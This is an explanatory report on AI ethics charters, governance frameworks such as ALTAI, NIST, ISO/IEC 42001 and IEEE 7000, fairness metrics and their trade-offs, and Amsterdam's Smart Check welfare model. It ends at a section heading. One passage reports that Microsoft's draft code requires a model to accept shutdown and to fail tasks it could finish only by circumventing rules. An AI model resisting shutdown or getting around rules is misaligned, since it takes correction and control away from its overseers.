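The charter that the Ditchley Foundation published on 4 December 2026 shows how little AI ethics charters have changed. According to the headlines that Thesis9 lists, three of its ten principles are about what AI has to offer: it is an essential engine of human progress, it can and should expand fulfilling work, and it can and should expand education for the young and disadvantaged. Three are about control: prudence at the frontier is common sense, power should not be unaccountable, and humans must remain accountable where the stakes are highest. The other four are that AI must serve people and the environment, that it should be safe, honest and transparent by design, that people should share its benefits and burdens fairly, and that these principles apply to the physical world as well as the digital one.

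Nearly all of this would fit into the surveys' categories, but none of the ten headlines mentions privacy or discrimination. The Asilomar list included privacy but not discrimination. The newer charter covers the environment, work and education, which the Asilomar list left out, but is vaguer about advanced AI. The Asilomar attendees called for strict controls on systems that improve or copy themselves. The newer charter's statement that "Prudence at the frontier is common sense" requires no action, though ABC News reports that the text also says developers are expected to address "potential existential risks".

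Thesis9, citing the news outlet Politico, reports that each principle comes with "practical implications". One is that people should be able to appeal to a human when AI plays a part in a very serious decision about them, for example in medicine, schooling or the courts. Someone could turn that into a procedure, but a rejected job applicant couldn't be sure that it covers hiring. Another is that data centres built without involving local communities may not be politically sustainable.

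The two charters differ most in how they were written. Both started with invited experts, but the Asilomar organisers described their method, set a 90% threshold for agreement, and published the signatories' names and some of their doubts. The Dumfries House text came out of about three months of confidential talks that included people from AI companies. The King said there had been robust debate and some disagreement, but outsiders can't tell what it was about.

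Confidentiality may have helped competitors speak frankly. It also makes the result harder to interpret, because a general sentence can mean that everyone agreed on it or that they couldn't agree on anything more specific.

*King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the charter also has no list of signatories. This weakens the argument that campaigners can quote the principles back at companies. George Osborne of OpenAI publicly welcomed the principles, so a journalist could quote him. If a company only sent people to the talks, the journalist would first have to show that it had accepted the principles.

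The Ditchley Foundation said it was not trying to prescribe regulation and that the principles could not settle every philosophical question, such as AI's "ultimate form". It offered them as values and limits that would help people "ask the right questions" when AI presents new dilemmas, and by that standard a shared agenda is a success.

### South Korea's principles and Microsoft's draft code

South Korea's government announced national AI ethics principles on 24 August 2026. They consist of three core values (human dignity, the common good and the sustainability of humanity) and seven principles: human-centredness, privacy protection, fairness and inclusiveness, accountability, safety, reliability and transparency. Lee (2026) reports in *Korea sets national principles for AI ethics* that they are a nonbinding reference for everyone from developers to users.

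A word count would show more agreement here, including on sustainability, which Jobin and colleagues had found so neglected. But in the Korean text the word means benefits for present and future generations of people, while in most of the older documents that used it, it meant protecting the environment or saving energy. The two ideas overlap, but a developer might take quite different first steps depending on which one they wanted to act on.

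Some of the Korean principles are more specific than the Dumfries House headlines. Organisations should process personal information only for specified purposes and only as far as necessary. People should get information about a system's use, limitations and decision-making criteria, particularly when it affects their rights, obligations or opportunities, which surely include job applications.

The government also plans case-based guidance and checklists for individual sectors. Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs a centre for AI policy at Gachon University, told Lee that the detail belongs in these. He thought treating the national principles as overly prescriptive could make them less useful, because ethical questions differ widely between systems and industries. If he is right, some of the vagueness is deliberate, and critics should judge the principles together with the checklists once both are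 available.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, is a different kind of charter because it addresses the company's own AI models. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), it also sets priorities, which other charters avoid doing, and puts human control before capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and it must fail a task that it can complete only by getting around the rules.

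A ranking like this settles one type of conflict in advance, between being useful and staying under control. It wouldn't help the hiring company decide whether to collect data on disability, because both sides of that conflict concern how to treat people. The code was still a draft, and Microsoft had not yet used it in training. Microsoft intends to use a revised version to guide its model development from 2027.

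### Do people rank the principles alike?

If charters don't rank their principles, developers could ask the public to do so. Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, tested this with 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia. Each participant imagined a medical treatment, a bank loan application or a course of study that involved AI, then chose one AI system from each of 11 pairs. Each system came with four short descriptions, drawn at random from the 11 principles that Jobin and colleagues had identified. Participants might have to choose between a system with privacy and one with transparency, so they couldn't approve of everything, as charter writers can.

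The table compares how often the charters mentioned each principle with how strongly it influenced people's choices, measured relative to solidarity.

| Principle | Charters that mention it, out of 84 | Influence on choices |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | 0.16 |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | 0.18 |
| Non-maleficence | 60 | 0.14 |
| Responsibility | 60 | 0.12 |
| Privacy | 47 | 0.23 |
| Beneficence | 41 | 0.08 |
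| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | 0.05 |
| Trust | 28 | 0.15 |
| Sustainability | 14 | 0.02 |
| Dignity | 13 | 0.08 |
| Solidarity | 6 | 0 |

The two rankings are fairly similar, though users cared more about privacy and trust than the charter writers did. Most of the preferences were weak. These estimates imply that about 56% of people would choose a system that offered privacy over an otherwise identical one that offered solidarity.

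The ranking of the principles changed with the setting, with non-maleficence mattering most in medicine and justice in the loan application. Prospective students gave less weight than others to justice, non-maleficence and transparency. This supports Choi's view that one list can't provide the detail every industry needs.

Priorities also differed by country. Privacy influenced Australians' choices about five times as strongly as those of Chinese participants, who put justice and transparency first. Germans were close to the average. Carroll and colleagues attribute these differences to culture, but there are other possible reasons. They recruited the Chinese participants, who were on average almost ten years younger than the Americans, through a different online platform. Most principles also had less influence in China, so the Chinese results may partly reflect weaker preferences overall.

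The researchers grouped participants by their pattern of choices. The largest group, 47% of participants, showed a slight preference for responsibility and no clear preference for any other principle. The researchers called this group "ethically disengaged" and suggested that its members trust institutions to oversee AI. The choices alone can't confirm that explanation, because some of these people may have cared about all the principles equally or stopped paying attention after the first few pairs.

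Like the surveys of charters, the experiment measured agreement on words that people may understand differently. To keep the choices manageable, the researchers reduced each principle to a few words, such as "designed to be fair in operation". Two participants who chose that system could have had different ideas of what was fair, and one might have been unhappy with the system they got.

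## How does a procedural framework turn a value into steps?

A charter can call for fairness without saying how to achieve it, so a company that builds a ranking tool has to decide who will do what. Four voluntary frameworks can help. An expert group at the European Commission wrote questions for project teams to answer. The US standards agency NIST described the results a careful team should achieve. The international bodies ISO and IEC published a standard on how to run the whole organisation, and the engineering association IEEE published one on finding out what people value before anybody designs the system.

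### The European guidelines and their list of questions

The European Commission created its High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018. According to Smuha's *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the Commission wanted the group to produce one document of ethics guidelines and another of policy and investment recommendations. The first draft of the guidelines drew more than 500 comments, and the final version appeared in April 2019, according to the Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019).

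The guidelines start from four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. These are AI4People's five without beneficence. From them the group derived seven requirements:

- human agency and oversight, so that people can step in;
- technical robustness and safety, even when someone attacks the system;
- privacy and data governance, which also covers how good the data is;
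- transparency about how the system reaches its decisions;
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness, with access for disabled people;
- societal and environmental well-being, from energy use to effects on democracy;
- accountability, with a remedy for people the system harms.

"Requirement" is a generous word for these. In Mittelstadt's sequence, requirements come last and are specific, but "transparency" is still a topic.

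The High-Level Expert Group on AI was more specific in the questions it wrote under each heading. It tested a first set with companies and other organisations in the second half of 2019, held fifty in-depth interviews about it, and published the revised set in July 2020 as *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*. A team that uses ALTAI should include data scientists, lawyers, managers, purchasing staff and the people who will work with the system. Before answering the questions, the team should assess the system's effects on fundamental rights, such as privacy and non-discrimination.

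Most of the questions take the form "Did you...?" Under human oversight, the team behind the ranking tool would state whether a person can intervene in every decision or only monitors the tool in operation, and whether there is a "stop button" or a procedure for aborting safely. Under well-being, they would say whether they consulted the recruiters whose work the tool will change. Under accountability, they would say whether independent outsiders can audit the tool.

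A team can also answer the questions online. According to Insight Centre's *How to complete ALTAI*, the web tool then produces recommendations and a chart of how well the system meets the seven requirements. The chart reflects only the organisation's own answers and helps identify areas for improvement. The expert group does not guarantee that a system assessed with ALTAI meets the requirements.

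The list and the guidelines are still voluntary and available for download. The European Commission calls the list an "accessible and dynamic checklist" on its *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* web page. Unlike pilots using a checklist, organisations may leave out ALTAI questions that they consider irrelevant, or add their own.

### NIST's four functions, and the revision of 2026

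NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is also voluntary. The OECD's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policies, describes its purpose as helping organisations manage risks when they design, develop, deploy or evaluate AI. NIST lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, one of which is "fair, with harmful bias managed", and divides the work into four functions. For the ranking tool, they would look roughly like this:

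- Govern: the company writes its policies, names the people responsible for AI risks and decides how much risk it will accept.
- Map: the team describes what the tool is for, whose applications it will rank and how it might harm them.
- Measure: the team tests the tool for the risks it has mapped, and records the results.
- Manage: the company decides which risks to deal with first, whether to launch, and how to respond if something goes wrong later.

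NIST's *AI RMF Core* chapter (2023) divides each of these functions into categories, subcategories and then specific actions and outcomes. NIST warns that the actions "do not constitute a checklist" and need not happen in order. Many entries describe a finished state, for example that the team has evaluated fairness and bias and documented the results. A company can see what it should have at the end, but has to work out for itself how to get there. EPIC, a US privacy organisation, interprets the Measure function in its guide *Framing the Risk Management Framework* as a call for regular testing, including tests of fairness.

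The framework is now changing for political as well as technical reasons. In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan that instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, as NIST notes in its online edition. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a set of slides from March, still listed the removal among the agency's tasks. On 9 December, NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which the agency now also uses as the heading for its AI work in general. The emblem published with the draft still shows the same four functions.

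The White House's instruction doesn't mention bias or discrimination. Version 1.0 has a category under Govern for diversity, equity and inclusion among the people who manage AI risks, but it puts testing systems for bias under Measure, so NIST could delete the category and keep the tests. The deletion could still affect the tests, because a team can't compare a group's results with everyone else's until somebody thinks of that group, and people tend to think of groups they know. Until NIST adopts a final text, version 1.0 is the finished framework, and companies that built their procedures on it are free to keep them.

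### ISO/IEC 42001 and certification

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management-system standard, which means it sets rules for how an organisation runs its processes. A certificate confirms that the organisation follows those rules, not that any particular product is good. Companies have long used standards of this type for quality and information security, so many already employ people who know how to prepare for the audits.

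The company with the ranking tool would first decide which of its activities the system covers. Its senior managers would adopt an AI policy and assign roles. Staff would then assess the risks that AI poses to the organisation's own objectives and, separately, the impact that each AI system could have on individuals and society. The two are easily confused. The risk assessment would include a possible lawsuit by rejected applicants, while the impact assessment would include the harm to those applicants of not getting the job, whether or not they sue.

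The company then selects controls, which are specific measures such as checking the quality of training data or setting criteria for tests. The standard lists controls in an annex, and the company has to explain in writing which controls it needs and why it has left out the others. Later, internal auditors check whether staff do what the documents describe, and senior managers review the results. If the company wants a certificate, it hires an outside certification body to do a separate audit.

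Two related standards followed in 2025. Schlenoff, who works on standardisation for the IEEE's robotics society, includes both in a conference timeline of AI standards. ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on impact assessments, including when to carry one out, whom to consider, what to record and when to repeat it. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for certification bodies, since a certificate is worth little if the auditors don't understand AI. Schlenoff adds that, as of February 2026, no consensus standards existed for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks without waiting for instructions at each step. A company whose ranking tool also wrote to applicants and booked their interviews could still certify its management system, but no agreed technical standard would cover the agent.

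Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations*, find that the NIST framework gives little guidance on who should do what when several departments share the work. They find ISO/IEC 42001 clearer on this, but it assumes an organisation can carry out what its head office decides, and many large companies can't.

### IEEE 7000 and the values of the people affected

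IEEE 7000, published in 2021 and adopted by ISO in 2022, applies to many kinds of system, including AI. A team using it has to find out early, while the design can still change, which values matter for its own system, whereas the other three frameworks come with a ready-made list of values or objectives.

For the ranking tool, the team would first describe how and where recruiters will use it, and list the people it could affect. These include applicants, recruiters, and people who might not apply once they hear that a machine reads the applications. The team would then discuss the idea with representatives of these groups, using questions from several ethical traditions about what good or harm could result, which duties the tool might lead people to neglect, and how it would affect the character of those who use it.

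In such a discussion, a woman who spent two years caring for her father might object to a hiring tool that ranks her lower because of the gap in her career. The team would record her objection under fairness in a register of values, and managers would decide its priority. An engineer could then write a requirement that a gap spent caring for a relative must not lower an applicant's rank, and derive a test from it. The tool would score pairs of applications that are identical except for the gap, and the scores in each pair must not differ by more than two points out of 100.

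Each item in the register links back to the one before it, so if another engineer wants to delete the test a year later because it slows down releases, he can trace it to the discussion that led to it. A charter can't provide this record. But the requirements depend on who took part in the discussion. If none of the participants had ever taken a career break, the team might not have written this requirement, and its register would look just as complete.

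IEEE has since added a standard on algorithmic bias, IEEE 7003. It includes a "bias profile", a document in which developers record how they considered bias over the system's lifecycle.

### Fairness, from principle to test

A company could combine several of these frameworks, although their drafters didn't design them as a single system. For example, it could take its principle and questions from the European group, its measurement task from NIST and its controls from ISO.

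The framework begins with the principle of fairness, which means the company can't dismiss a complaint about unequal treatment as irrelevant to its software. But the principle doesn't define fairness. In ALTAI's glossary, the High-Level Expert Group on AI describes it as "a variety of ideas", including equity, impartiality and non-discrimination. The glossary also distinguishes between equal treatment and a procedural side, the ability to obtain relief when someone has violated your rights. A company could do well on the first and badly on the second if it shortlisted men and women at the same rate but ignored every appeal.

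The matching requirement, on diversity, non-discrimination and fairness, narrows this to unfair bias, accessibility, and the participation of the people affected, so the company has to consider problems it might have overlooked. For example, if a blind applicant can't complete the online form with a screen reader, she isn't counted when the company compares shortlisting rates, and the tool could pass every statistical test while excluding her.

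The requirement leaves the company to decide which groups to compare. ALTAI's questions on fundamental rights name 14 grounds of discrimination, including sex, ethnic or social origin, religion, disability and age, and ALTAI's expert group says the list isn't complete. The company knows its applicants' sex but not their religion, and only some have told it about a disability. It could easily end up testing only for unfairness between groups that its records identify.

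The next ALTAI questions are about the definition of fairness. In the first version, from 2019, the opening question was whether the team had "an adequate working definition", as quoted in *Considerations in assessing trustworthy AI*. In the final version, it is whether the team's definition is "commonly used and implemented in any phase" of setting up the system. This is arguably worse because it merges two questions, assumes the team has a definition, and lets a team answer yes if it applied its definition in just one phase.

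But the final version also adds an important question about whether the team consulted the affected communities on the correct definition. It keeps the 2019 questions about whether the team considered alternatives and whether it has a way to measure the definition it chose.

The hiring company might answer that it compares the shortlisting rates of men and women. It also considered comparing only equally qualified men and women, but its managers couldn't agree on how to judge qualifications without relying on the past hiring decisions the tool had learned from. When it consulted a group of recent applicants, most preferred the second definition. ALTAI has no rule for whose view should prevail, so the company can answer "yes" to the question about consultation and keep its own definition.

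Now the NIST task applies, which is to evaluate fairness and bias and document the results. The team already has figures from the trial run. After seeing them, the engineers retrain the tool and try it on the same 1,000 applications.

| | Men shortlisted, out of 600 | Women shortlisted, out of 400 | Difference | Women's rate as a share of men's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 120 (20%) | 40 (10%) | 10 points | 50% |
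| Retrained version | 108 (18%) | 52 (13%) | 5 points | 72% |

One manager proposes that the two rates should differ by no more than five percentage points. Another proposes that the women's rate should be at least 80% of the men's. Both rules sound reasonable, and the first version of the tool fails both. The retrained version passes the five-point rule but fails the 80% rule.

The choice of rule matters even more for a popular job. If the tool shortlisted 4% of men and 1% of women, the three-point difference would easily pass the first manager's rule, even though men would be four times as likely to be shortlisted. Under NIST's framework, somebody must run a test and record the result. The framework includes neither manager's rule, so a company could follow it using either one or a different measure.

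### From the test to the launch

The company has also decided to use ISO/IEC 42001, so it selects a control that requires it to define how it will test the tool and what counts as passing. It writes down the five-point rule. If the team skips the test because the launch date is close, an auditor who asks for the results will find there are none, and the company will have to correct the problem to keep its certificate. If the team uses a different measure from the one in its documents, the auditor can object to that as well.

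ISO/IEC 42001 sets no number, though, so the auditor can't use it to show that five points is too many. The company could have written down two points or fifteen. It must still assess the tool's impact on individuals, and a good auditor may ask how it chose its number.

The record should cover trade-offs as well as the result, because the expert group wanted teams to identify conflicts between requirements, make a reasoned decision about each one and document it. Recruiters reviewed both shortlists without knowing which version of the tool had produced each. They considered 128 of the 160 applicants on the first shortlist worth interviewing, and 120 of the 160 on the second. The company has to write down that it accepted a shortlist the recruiters considered slightly weaker in exchange for a smaller gap between men and women. It might add that the recruiters aren't neutral judges, since some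 of them made the hiring decisions from which the tool learned.

A useful record would also include the definition the applicants preferred, the 80% rule the company rejected, and the names of those who made these choices. A lawyer, a regulator or a new manager could then challenge the decision. If the record contained only the line "difference five points, within tolerance", they wouldn't know there had been a choice to make. None of the frameworks requires the company to show the full record to a rejected applicant.

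In the last step, under NIST's Manage function, someone determines whether development or deployment should go ahead. Here the executive sees that the tool has passed the company's test and approves it. If it had failed, she would have had to make and record a decision, but under NIST's framework she could still have launched the tool unless a company rule prevented it.

Catapang (2026), in *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future*, proposes building such rules into the software that developers use to release their systems. At each stage of its lifecycle, a system would have to pass three gates. The first sets numerical thresholds for performance and safety, the second requires legal and procedural checks, and the third limits carbon emissions and water use. A system that misses a threshold either doesn't advance or goes back to an earlier version. Catapang developed this approach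 because the NIST framework, the IEEE 7000 series and the EU's AI Act often lack controls that a company can enforce from beginning to end.

A gate would help with the executive who ignores a failed test. The company has to set the threshold in advance, so it would be harder to adjust once the results are in. A gate wouldn't help the two managers choose between their rules, because Catapang takes its fairness measures from the existing literature and someone still has to pick one. The proposal is also untested. Its evaluation plan fixes the criteria for success beforehand, but there are no results yet.

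### Why the drafters left the choices open

The most practical reason the four groups of experts chose not to set a numerical limit is that AI systems do very different things. The expert group intended ALTAI for "flexible use", depending on an organisation's sector. A five-point limit on the difference between shortlisting rates makes some sense for hiring. A similar limit would make no sense for software that looks for skin cancer in photographs, because if the disease is more common in one group, the software should flag more people in that group. The important measure for that software is how many cancers it misses in each group.

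Laws also differ, so a company that operates in several countries may have to satisfy a different standard in each, as Jafari Meimandi and colleagues point out. A number that is lawful in one country could be too lax in another, and a voluntary framework can't override either country's law.

A further reason was that the European group wanted the questions to encourage "thoughtful reflection". It thought organisations would benefit most from engaging with them actively. A team that has to defend its own definition of fairness may discover that its members disagree. If ALTAI had supplied the definition, they might have calculated the figure without discovering this.

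These are good reasons not to put one threshold into a document for every industry and country, but weaker reasons for letting each company set its own. The hiring company wants to launch its tool, so it has an interest in choosing a test that the tool will pass. Professional associations, trade unions, sector regulators or courts could instead set a measure for recruitment software in one country. AI4People recommended something like this when it called for agreed measures of trustworthiness.

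A company can also reduce the conflict of interest on its own if it fixes the measure before anyone sees the results, publishes it, or lets the people it consults choose between several options. All four frameworks allow these steps, and ALTAI's question about consulting communities encourages them. But a company that takes only the first step can still use ALTAI, follow NIST and obtain an ISO certificate.

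### One policy in more than fifty business units

The study by Jafari Meimandi and colleagues shows how much can vary when the people who apply a policy also interpret it. Researchers from Stanford University and the luxury-goods group LVMH assessed a multinational company with more than 50 business units in retail, hospitality and other industries. Each unit had its own data, developers and authority to launch AI systems. Head office had issued a responsible-AI charter for all units, with principles such as explainability, fairness and privacy, but each unit had to work out how to comply.

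From June 2024, the researchers examined some of the AI systems the company had developed itself, giving priority to those that were used often or carried high risks. These included systems for recommending products, forecasting sales and choosing audiences for marketing. The researchers sent out written questions, interviewed data scientists, project leads, lawyers and managers, and compared the answers with the available documents.

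They found that some units included fairness metrics when they evaluated their models, while others looked only at performance. The quality of documentation also varied with a team's expertise and resources, and with how important or risky the team considered the system. Whether a unit followed the guidance depended heavily on personal relationships and on whether someone there championed it.

The units had tools from head office for explaining models, assessing fairness and measuring environmental impact, but their teams had trouble connecting these tools to the charter. One question that often went unanswered was, in the researchers' wording, "Which RAI [responsible AI] metrics matter for this use case?" The two managers got stuck at the same point, but these teams all worked in one company, with one charter and a shared set of tools.

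Some of the variation may be harmless. A model that forecasts how many handbags a shop will sell in December probably doesn't need a fairness metric, but one that decides who sees an advertisement might. The researchers don't report how many units tested for fairness or which systems went untested, so we can't tell how often a team skipped a test it should have run. Without access to code or data, they also couldn't check whether any system treated people unfairly. The company was still building its central compliance checks at the time, so the policy had little enforcement, and stricter checks might have made the units more alike.

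The variation also affected what happened after launch. There was often no single route for escalating a high-risk project, and a unit might deal with an incident internally without telling the others. One unit could go on using a jointly developed model after another had discovered that it worked badly for older customers. This was a serious possibility because more than half of the company's AI systems had been developed jointly at group level.

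Jafari Meimandi and colleagues propose a compromise with three layers. Head office would set minimum standards for everyone, including a way to identify high-risk uses and a clear definition of roles. Every business unit would have to document its models and track where its data came from, for example. Head office would also provide training, advice and a set of tools, such as fairness metrics, from which the units could choose what suits them. The units would apply the standards and tools to their own systems, monitor those systems and report incidents.

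## Why is fairness hard to turn into a procedure?

The two managers at the hiring company disagreed about how far apart men's and women's shortlisting rates could be, but neither asked whether shortlisting rates were the right thing to compare. Researchers have proposed dozens of other measures of fairness. A tool can do well on one and badly on another, and for some of the most common measures this is usually unavoidable.

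### Three measures

The measures are easiest to explain for a tool that flags people. Suppose a city uses software to pick out benefit applications that contain a serious error, and officials then investigate the applicants it flags. Write Y = 1 for an application that really contains such an error and Y = 0 for one that doesn't. P(flag | Y = 0) then means the probability that the tool flags an application, given that the application is correct. Someone who wants to compare two groups of applicants could ask for any of these:

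- Equal selection rates. The tool flags the same share of each group, so P(flag) is the same in both. Both managers' rules were of this type, and so is the "impact ratio" in New York City's law on hiring audits.
- Equal error rates. The false positive rate, FPR = P(flag | Y = 0), is the share of correct applications that the tool flags anyway. The false negative rate or miss rate, FNR = P(no flag | Y = 1), is the share of faulty applications that it misses. Each rate has to be the same in both groups.
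- Equal precision. Precision, also called positive predictive value, is PPV = P(Y = 1 | flag). Of the applications the tool flags, it is the share flagged correctly.

Each measure reflects a plausible complaint. People may resent officials investigating their group more often than others. An applicant who made no mistake can object if her chance of being investigated depends on her group. If flags for one group are wrong more often, investigators have a reason to treat the same flag differently depending on the person's group.

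These complaints conflicted in 2016 over COMPAS, software that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2021) recounts the dispute. Journalists at ProPublica looked at defendants in Broward County, Florida, who were not arrested again within two years. COMPAS had labelled the Black defendants in this group "high risk" 1.9 times as often as the white defendants. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label meant about the same probability of reoffending for both races. Both were correct, because ProPublica was measuring error rates and Northpointe was measuring precision.

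### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the COMPAS result was no coincidence. In any group, the measures are related by an identity:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of the group that has the property the tool is meant to detect. The identity follows from counting. In a group of N people, pN have made a serious error, and the tool correctly flags (1−FNR) × pN of them. For each correct flag there are (1−PPV)/PPV wrong ones. At a precision (PPV) of 80%, for example, there is one wrong flag for every four correct ones. Multiplying the number of correct flags by this ratio gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing that by the (1−p)N people who made no error gives the false positive rate.

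If two groups have the same precision and miss rate, only the base rate, p, can still differ on the right-hand side of the equation. So if the base rates differ, the false positive rates must differ too. For example, suppose a tool has a precision of 80% and a miss rate of 20% in each of two groups of 1,000 applicants, with base rates of 50% and 20%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications with a serious error | 500 | 200 |
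| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Missed | 100 | 40 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| Miss rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |

An applicant who made no error is four times as likely to be investigated if she belongs to group A. This can happen even if the tool doesn't use group membership and nobody intended it.

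The city could try to fix this, but each fix makes something else worse. If it keeps precision at 80% and lowers group A's false positive rate to 5%, the tool can catch only 100 of the group's 500 errors, a miss rate of 80%. If it instead raises group B's false positive rate to 20%, officials investigate another 120 people who did nothing wrong, and precision in that group drops to 50%. Equal selection rates don't help either. If the tool flags 350 people in each group, at least 150 of those in group B must be innocent, because only 200 people there made an error.

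Chouldechova found a smaller difference in base rates in the Broward County data, where 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Even so, if the tool were equally precise for both groups, it could lower the Black defendants' false positive rate to that of white defendants only by missing about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended. She thought it might sometimes be best to give up equal precision, for example by using a different cut-off for each group. Green warns that US anti-discrimination law would generally bar separate cut-offs.

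### The theorem about scores

Many tools give people a score instead of a flag. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that estimate probabilities. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who receive a score of 30%, 30% really have the property, and likewise for every other score.
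- Balance for the negative class: people without the property have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people with the property have the same average score in both groups.

A tool can satisfy all three only if it predicts perfectly or if the groups have equal base rates.

The two groups of benefit applicants show why. Let x be the average score of people who made no error and y the average score of those who did. Balance means that x and y are the same in both groups. Calibration means that each group's average score equals its base rate. So 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5 in group A, and 0.8x + 0.2y = 0.2 in group B. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which requires the tool to predict perfectly who made an error. If the base rates were equal, there would be only one equation, and the city could satisfy it by giving everybody the same score. That would meet all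 three standards of fairness but wouldn't help the city decide whom to investigate.

Kleinberg and colleagues point out that this conflict applies equally to human decision-makers. A city therefore can't escape it by giving the work back to its caseworkers.

### Is approximate fairness enough?

Few people would call a tool unfair because its precision was 80% in one group and 79% in the other. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) therefore allowed each measure to differ slightly between groups. With a tolerance of five percentage points, they found many acceptable combinations of precision, false positive rate and miss rate, as long as the groups' base rates differ by less than about 20 points.

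Suppose group B's base rate were 40% instead of 20%. A tool that caught 320 of its 400 errors and wrongly flagged 96 people would have a precision of 77% and a false positive rate of 16%, both within five points of group A's 80% and 20%. At the original base rate of 20%, raising group B's false positive rate to 15% would mean wrongly flagging 120 people along with the 160 flagged correctly. Precision would then be 57%, 23 points below group A's.

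Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved that approximate fairness requires approximately equal base rates or approximately perfect prediction. Bell and colleagues' findings are consistent with this, but they show that "approximately" can cover differences that are common in practice. They also tested this on five real datasets, including Ukrainian exam results and Taiwanese loans. For most of the comparisons in their main results, they could select a group of people that met all three standards without losing precision. But they made these selections with a program that already had everyone's outcomes. This proves that a fair selection exists, but not that a tool could find it from the information available beforehand. In the two hardest comparisons, no selection of any size worked. In one of them, the base rates were only six percentage points apart but both low, at about 4% and 11%.

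Green instead argues that the conflict is so painful because analysts look only at the moment of decision. A government could also reduce the inequalities that lead to different base rates, or make a bad result less harmful. The theorem would still hold, but group A's higher false positive rate would matter much less if a flag led to a friendly phone call about a missing form than if it led to a visit from an investigator. This is good advice for a city that writes its own rules, but it is less help to an official who has a fixed number of investigators and has to decide this week where to send them.

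When the people flagged get help instead of being investigated, miss rates matter most, as they did for the skin-cancer software. Bell and colleagues give the example of a school that offers tutoring to pupils it expects to fail.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019 Amsterdam's welfare department began designing Smart Check, a model to decide which new benefit applications needed further investigation. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw jointly published an investigation of it in June 2025. The city had good reason to be careful, because the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the city aimed less to catch fraudsters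 than to keep people out of debt, since applicants who receive too much have to pay back the excess.

The city took nearly every precaution that the frameworks recommend. It chose a type of model whose predictions people can inspect. The model used 15 pieces of information, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits. The city left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. The *Researchworthiness* entry in the government's online Algorithm Register lists assessments of the model's effects on data protection and human rights. Under the procedure it describes, one employee would review each flag, another would investigate, and a third would make the final decision. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission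 and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project.

The Participation Council had 15 members, including benefit recipients and their advocates. City staff first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021, and its criticism led the city to use fewer variables and to drop age. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It argued that the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

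Chouldechova's identity gives some support to that argument. If 3% of 1,000 applications are fraudulent, a tool with group B's error rates would catch 24 of the 30 frauds and wrongly flag about 49 people, or about two for every fraud it caught. Smart Check was also looking for honest mistakes, which are more common, so its precision could have been better than this. Open Research Amsterdam, a city website, credits the council with "valuable input" on the design and use of the algorithm, but its summary doesn't mention that the council wanted the project to end.

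The city chose a fairness measure that isn't among the three above. Officials wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so they tried to equalise the false positive share, which is the number of wrongly flagged people divided by the number of people in the group. But this measure doesn't account for how many people in the group are innocent. In group A, the tool wrongly flagged 100 of 1,000 people, a share of 10%. If 900 of 1,000 people in another group had made an error and the tool flagged all of the other 100, the share would also be 10%, even though every innocent person in that group would face an investigation.

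In May 2022 the city tested its first model on about a year of past applications. Investigators checked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports published the following figures for the original model.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
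| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last. The figures imply base rates of about 47% and 60%, so some conflict between the measures was inevitable. By the city's own measure, the model was biased against non-Dutch applicants, although it didn't use nationality. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also checked its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they had the opposite bias, more often wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women.

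### Reweighting and the pilot

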